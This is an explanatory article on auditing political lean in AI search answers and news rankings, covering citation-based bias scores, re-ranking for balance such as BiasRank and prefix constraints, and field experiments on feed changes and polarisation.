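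Dai and colleagues also ran controlled experiments to find the cause. The models preferred outlets known to be left-leaning, but not left-leaning content as such. They could recognise an outlet's politics almost perfectly from its name but had trouble judging an article's politics from its text. Outlet labels are the right tool for measuring this kind of bias because the model is reacting to the outlet. An auditor could test another system for it by supplying the same articles with the outlets' names removed or swapped.

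### One label per answer

Researchers score AI systems by pooling thousands of answers, because a single answer contains too few news citations to score. Answers in Yang's data averaged between five and six citations, but only about one news citation for every two answers. An auditor who wanted 300 news citations, as many as a large audit of a news aggregator uses, would need about 600 answers to questions like those in Yang's data. Asking only about the news would produce more news citations per answer, but the questions would no longer represent what people ask.

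Low coverage makes the problem worse. Aral and colleagues used labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rated 18.7% of the domains cited in AI Overviews and 20.8% of those in ordinary results. If every answer cited six domains, each with an 18.7% chance of being rated, 29% of answers would have no rated source and another 40% would have exactly one. An answer with one rated source can only score as entirely left, entirely centre or entirely right, so the average size of the per-answer scores would reflect coverage more than one-sidedness.

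The 18.7% isn't directly comparable with Yang's 98.6%, because Yang counted labels only among news sites. His labels cover about 9% of all citations, less than half of Aral and colleagues' figure. Many unlabelled sites in both studies are shops, reference works and company pages, which may have no political lean to measure. Coverage of news and political sites alone is therefore more useful.

Broad categories can also create an apparent shift in political lean. Aral and colleagues counted sites that Media Bias/Fact Check calls "pro-science" as centre. If AI Overviews cite more science sites than ordinary results do, their sources will look more centrist even if the news outlets among them are the same.

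A study from Iceland shows how much a score based on few citations can change. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) tested Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union, as Iceland prepared for an August 2026 referendum on resuming membership talks. They put 287 questions to a Gemini model with web search. The model cited an average of 5.8 sources in the answers that experts reviewed. Across all 287 answers, only 153 references led to news outlets covered by a national survey of media use.

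The researchers used the survey to score each outlet as the share of its readers on the right minus the share on the left, relative to the whole population. The cited outlets averaged +0.17, a lean to the right. The model never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most used news source.

Einarsson and colleagues also ran the same questions through the same model and search tool a few days apart from the main test, with a nearly identical prompt. The main difference was that the model had to return its sources as a structured list instead of writing them at the end of a free-text answer. The average was −0.01, and RÚV received 50 citations. Removing a list of recommended websites from the prompt had much less effect, as the average stayed at −0.01 and RÚV again received 50 citations.

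An auditor would have reached opposite conclusions about RÚV from these two set-ups. The sample should therefore come from the product people use, because a developer interface or a request for a tidy list may change the sources. Repeating each question on several days and reporting how much the score varies between runs would also show whether a lean is stable.

### When the text doesn't match its sources

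People on a news page see the headlines and open the articles that interest them, but many people who get an AI answer read only the answer. Aral and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew analysis in which people clicked an ordinary Google result on 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one. The lean of the answer's text may therefore matter more than the lean of the articles it cites.

The average lean of an AI answer's citations can differ widely from the average weighted by how much of the text each source supports. Suppose an answer cites two left-wing articles, scored −1 each, and two right-wing articles, scored +1 each. The citations average 0. If the left-wing articles support six of the answer's eight sentences and the right-wing ones support two, the weighted average is (2 − 6)/8 = −0.50. Weighting citations by position doesn't help, because they usually appear in the order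 the text uses them, and the first may support only a minor detail.

Weighting by sentences works only if the sources support the sentences that cite them. Aral and colleagues cite a study of medical questions in which 50% to 90% of answers, depending on the model, weren't fully supported by their sources. An auditor would have to read the cited pages to find out which ones had shaped the text.

Scoring the text itself avoids that step. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) asked four models to write neutral summaries of 1,018 political news reports from centrist outlets, then measured how similar each summary was to left-wing and right-wing reports on the same event. For all four models, the better summaries were closer to the left-wing reports. Gemini's were slightly further right than those of GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen, but by at most 0.005 on the similarity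 scale, which is too small for a reader to notice.

An outlet score would be 0 for all of these summaries, because all the sources were centrist. But a summary can be closer to the left-wing reports simply because the original article was. To isolate the model's effect, an auditor can measure the original article's similarity to each side in the same way and subtract it from the summary's similarity.

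## What happens when a platform reorders its lists to score as balanced?

A platform can lower its bias score by re-ranking, which means moving articles up or down a list after an initial ranking by relevance. This usually makes the list somewhat less relevant, and a list can score zero while still giving readers very little from one side.

### Trading relevance for balance

The platform starts with a set of candidate articles, each with a relevance score and a lean. It then looks for the list with the highest value of

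(1 − λ) × average relevance − λ × size of the average lean

where λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much balance matters. At 0, the platform ranks by relevance alone.

Suppose six articles compete for four places on a page.

| Article | Relevance | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | −1 |
| B | 0.9 | −1 |
| C | 0.8 | −1 |
| D | 0.7 | 0 |
| E | 0.6 | +1 |
| F | 0.3 | +1 |

The four most relevant articles are A, B, C and D. With λ at 0.2, the value of that page is 0.8 × 0.85 − 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.53. Replacing C with E raises the value to 0.8 × 0.80 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.59, and no other set of four articles has a higher value.

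| λ | Page | Average lean | Average relevance | Relevance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C, D | −0.75 | 0.85 | 0% |
| 0.2 | A, B, D, E | −0.25 | 0.80 | 6% |
| 0.4 | A, B, E, F | 0 | 0.70 | 18% |

Moving the lean from −0.75 to −0.25 lowers relevance by 0.05, but moving it the rest of the way lowers relevance by another 0.10, because the only right-wing article left is barely relevant. How much relevance a list loses when it is balanced therefore depends on how many relevant articles the scarcer side has.

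### BiasRank: demoting slanted wording

Menzner and Leidner (2025), in *Bias-Mitigating News Search with BiasRank*, tested a similar trade-off on news search. Their system, BiasRank, gives each article the score

(1 − λ) × relevance + λ × (1 − bias)

Bias here means slanted wording in either direction, not left-right lean. A language model finds the biased sentences in an article and rates the strength of each from 0 to 1. The article's bias score is the average of the share of its sentences that are biased and the mean strength of those biased sentences. If 5 of 20 sentences are biased with a mean strength of 0.6, the article scores (0.25 + 0.60)/2 = 0.425. An article with only one biased sentence in 100 scores higher, at 0.455, if that sentence has a strength of 0.9. Because the model treats quotations like any other sentence, a single strongly biased quotation can push a neutral report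 down the list.

BiasRank scores each article separately, so it favours neutrally worded articles, whereas the formula for lean also scores a list as balanced if it pairs a left-wing article with a right-wing one. Menzner and Leidner leave open whether a neutral list or a balanced mix serves readers better.

To test the system, they added 85 Fox News articles they considered biased to about 1.3 million Reuters documents, which they assumed were mostly neutral. They ran 40 queries on 17 topics, such as same-sex marriage and the American carmaker bailout, and re-ranked the top 40 results for each. The table shows the average changes in the top ten with BM25, a standard search method. Relevance is the share of results that the researchers judged relevant, and rated bias is the share in which the model found any bias.

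| λ | Relevance | Rated bias | Bias measured by planted articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −4% | −29% | −12% |
| 0.5 | −13% | −66% | −41% |
| 0.75 | −34% | −100% | −73% |

At the strongest setting, re-ranking reduced the relevance of the top ten results by about a third. Across all 40 results, relevance weighted by position fell by 16%. Menzner and Leidner call the loss of relevance negligible, which is fair for the mildest setting but not for the strongest. For some queries, re-ranking even improved relevance, because a relevant neutral article replaced an irrelevant biased one.

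The rated bias is a weak test because the same model re-ranks the articles and grades the result. Menzner and Leidner showed this by replacing the model's ratings with random numbers. They measured success as the fall in bias minus the fall in relevance. Over all 40 results, the random numbers averaged 0.08 and the real model 0.13. When only the planted articles counted as biased, the random numbers scored about 0 and the model 0.16. An auditor of a platform that balances its lists should likewise score them with labels the platform didn't use.

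Because all the planted articles came from Fox News, demoting them also moved the results to the left, even though BiasRank doesn't take into account whether an article leans left or right. The same would happen on a real platform if one side's outlets used more loaded language.

### Diversifying Korean news by stance

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Journalism-Guided Agentic In-Context Learning for News Stance Detection*, used re-ranking to mix viewpoints. They simulated ten readers who had each read one article, and retrieved the 20 articles most similar to it from a collection on four issues. They then re-ranked these using maximum marginal relevance, a standard method that picks articles one at a time, favouring relevant ones that differ from those already picked. One version compared only the articles' text, while the other also used a language model's predictions of whether each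 article supported, opposed or was neutral on the issue.

The researchers converted these stances by hand into progressive, moderate or conservative labels for each issue. In the table, diversity is the entropy of the mix of labels, and precision is the share of articles that are relevant.

| | Diversity, top 5 | Precision, top 5 | Diversity, top 10 | Precision, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar articles | 0.535 | 1.000 | 0.723 | 0.983 |
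| Re-ranked by text | 0.622 | 0.975 | 0.764 | 0.969 |
| Re-ranked by text and stance | 0.647 | 0.983 | 0.793 | 0.971 |

Re-ranking increased diversity with almost no loss of precision, but most of the gain came from comparing the articles' text. In the top five, the stance predictions added only 0.025 of the total gain of 0.112. With ten simulated readers, a difference that small could be chance. The best version of the prediction method labelled only 68% of test articles correctly, so better labels might make stance more useful.

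### Balancing the top of the list as well

The four-article page with λ at 0.4 has an average lean of 0, but when sorted by relevance, its two left-wing articles come before its two right-wing ones. A rule that applies only to the whole list allows this. *Ranking and Rank Aggregation with Matroid Prefix Constraints* (2026) defines such a rule as a minimum and maximum share for each group in the top k. If each side must make up at least 40% of a top-10 list, the first six articles can all come from the left.

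A prefix is the start of a list, such as the top 1, top 2 or top 3. Prefix constraints set limits for each prefix as well as for the whole list. With a minimum of 40% for each side, rounded down, and no Centre articles, the top three must include at least one article from each side, and the top five at least two. The whole-list rule is the special case with only one prefix, as *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* (2022) points out. A platform could also set limits for only a few prefixes, such as the articles that fit on a phone screen.

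*FA*IR* (2017) introduced an algorithm that meets such minimums in rankings of people. It fills each place with the best remaining candidate unless the minimum requires a less qualified member of the protected group. If the top two places on the four-article page must include one article from each side, B and E swap places. The plain average stays at 0, but the running-average score, which gives the top article the most weight, moves from −0.58 to −0.33. It doesn't reach 0 because a left-wing article still comes first. *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* proposes choosing the order at random within the limits, which could give each side the top place some of the time.

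An experiment by Epstein and colleagues shows that the top of a list matters even when the whole list is balanced. All participants had access to the same 30 search results about the 2015 British election, 15 favouring David Cameron and 15 favouring Ed Miliband. When one candidate's pages all came first, votes for that candidate rose by 39%. A warning above the results reduced the rise to 22%, and a warning with a label on each result reduced it to 14%. The effect disappeared only when the results alternated between the two candidates.

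### Reaching zero without balance

A platform that aims for a balanced score can reach it without giving readers a better mix. Each ten-article list below scores close to zero, but the problem shows up on a second measure.

| List | Mean lean | Second measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Left and five Right articles | 0 | Variance | 4, the maximum |
| Two Lean Left articles and eight unrated ones, counted as 0 | −0.2 | Coverage | 20% |
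| Five articles from Lean Left outlets and five neutral ones from Lean Right outlets | 0 | Mean of article labels | −0.5 |
| Two Lean Left political stories and eight Centre sports stories | −0.2 | Mean lean of political stories | −1 |

In the first list, the platform gets a balanced score by pairing articles from opposite political extremes. The variance of the articles' lean scores shows this, but it doesn't show whether the articles are conspiratorial or hateful. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) therefore measures exposure to extremist material separately from ideological diversity, and reports how closely a list matches the user's own lean.

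Leaving out the unrated articles gives the second list a mean of −1, but that mean is based on only two articles, so the auditor should report coverage next to either score.

The third list takes unrepresentative articles from the scarcer side. A platform might do this with good intentions. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested an algorithm that looked for posts at odds with their source's usual politics, such as a prominent conservative expressing support for a Democrat. Such posts may reduce hostility between the parties, but under outlet labels the conservative's post would be counted as right-wing.

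Non-political stories are easy to find. In the data behind *D-RDW* (2025), a study of news recommenders, 79% of articles mentioned no party or other political entity. An auditor can score political stories separately and report their share of the list. A platform can also set a minimum share for political stories. One of Stray and colleagues' algorithms did this by making at least 15% of the posts in each batch political or social.

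### Should platforms balance their lists?

Supporters of balancing can argue that leaving a list alone isn't neutral, because any ranking favours some articles. Levy (*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, 2020) ran a field experiment on Facebook and found that the platform showed people fewer posts from newly followed outlets if those outlets were on the other political side. Epstein and Robertson (*A Replication of the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, 2016) propose an equal-time rule for election-related search results, which search engines could adopt voluntarily or governments could require. Earl and colleagues would balance each topic separately, because left-wing and right-wing outlets don't cover every topic equally.

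Opponents can object that balancing lets a platform decide where the political centre is and which views deserve more space. A legal requirement would give the government a say in those decisions. Equal shares can also create false balance. Menzner and Leidner answer a similar objection by arguing that people already let search engines decide what is relevant. But users can often tell when a search result is irrelevant, while they can't see which articles a platform demoted for their politics.

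The argument for balancing is strongest for searches about a two-candidate election, where the sides are clear and the order of results can affect votes. It is weaker for a general front page, where the platform would have to decide which stories are political and what share each side should get.

*Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026), a survey of research, warns that users may leave if diverse recommendations seem less relevant, which would defeat the purpose. It suggests adjusting the amount of diversity to each user's tolerance or letting users set it themselves. User control would partly answer the objection about platform power, but most people never change the default, so the platform's choice would still matter most.

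### How readers respond

The best field experiments find that news from the other side slightly reduces hostility towards the other party. Levy randomly offered American Facebook users up to four liberal or conservative outlets to follow, and about half followed at least one. Of the 37,494 people in the initial sample, 17,635 answered a second survey about two months later.

People visited the new outlets' websites even when they disagreed with the outlets' politics. The survey asked them to rate their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100. The gap between their ratings of their own party and the other party was 0.58 points smaller among people offered outlets from the other side than among those offered outlets from their own. Among people who followed the outlets because of the offer, the difference was 0.96 points. Levy found no effect on political opinions.

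Stray and colleagues changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months around the 2024 American election. One of their five algorithms added posts from 95 news outlets that NewsGuard and Ad Fontes rate as reliable. It drew 25% of these posts from left-leaning outlets, 50% from moderate outlets and 25% from right-leaning outlets. The added posts made up at most 15% of a user's feed.

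Hostility towards the other party, measured relative to feelings about one's own, fell by 0.044 standard deviations. However, users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.068 standard deviations), and their knowledge of the news didn't measurably improve. The experiment is only a rough test of balance, because the 25–50–25 mix describes the posts available to the algorithm, which then picked ones similar to those each user had already seen, without checking that the selection was still balanced. Adding reliable news of any lean might have had the same effect.

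Changing the tone of a feed may work as well as changing its lean. Another of the five algorithms moved compassionate and thoughtful posts up and insulting or outraged ones down, regardless of their politics. It reduced hostility by almost the same amount, 0.042 standard deviations, without a significant decline in users' experiences. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) also re-ranked posts on X by their hostility, and Stray and colleagues put the effect at 2.1 points on the 100-point scale after ten days.

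Showing people less from their own side may not be enough to reduce polarisation. Stray and colleagues cite an earlier Facebook experiment that moved posts from like-minded sources down the feed and found no effect on polarisation. Averages can also hide opposite reactions. Earl and colleagues cite research suggesting that some people become more polarised when they see diverse views.
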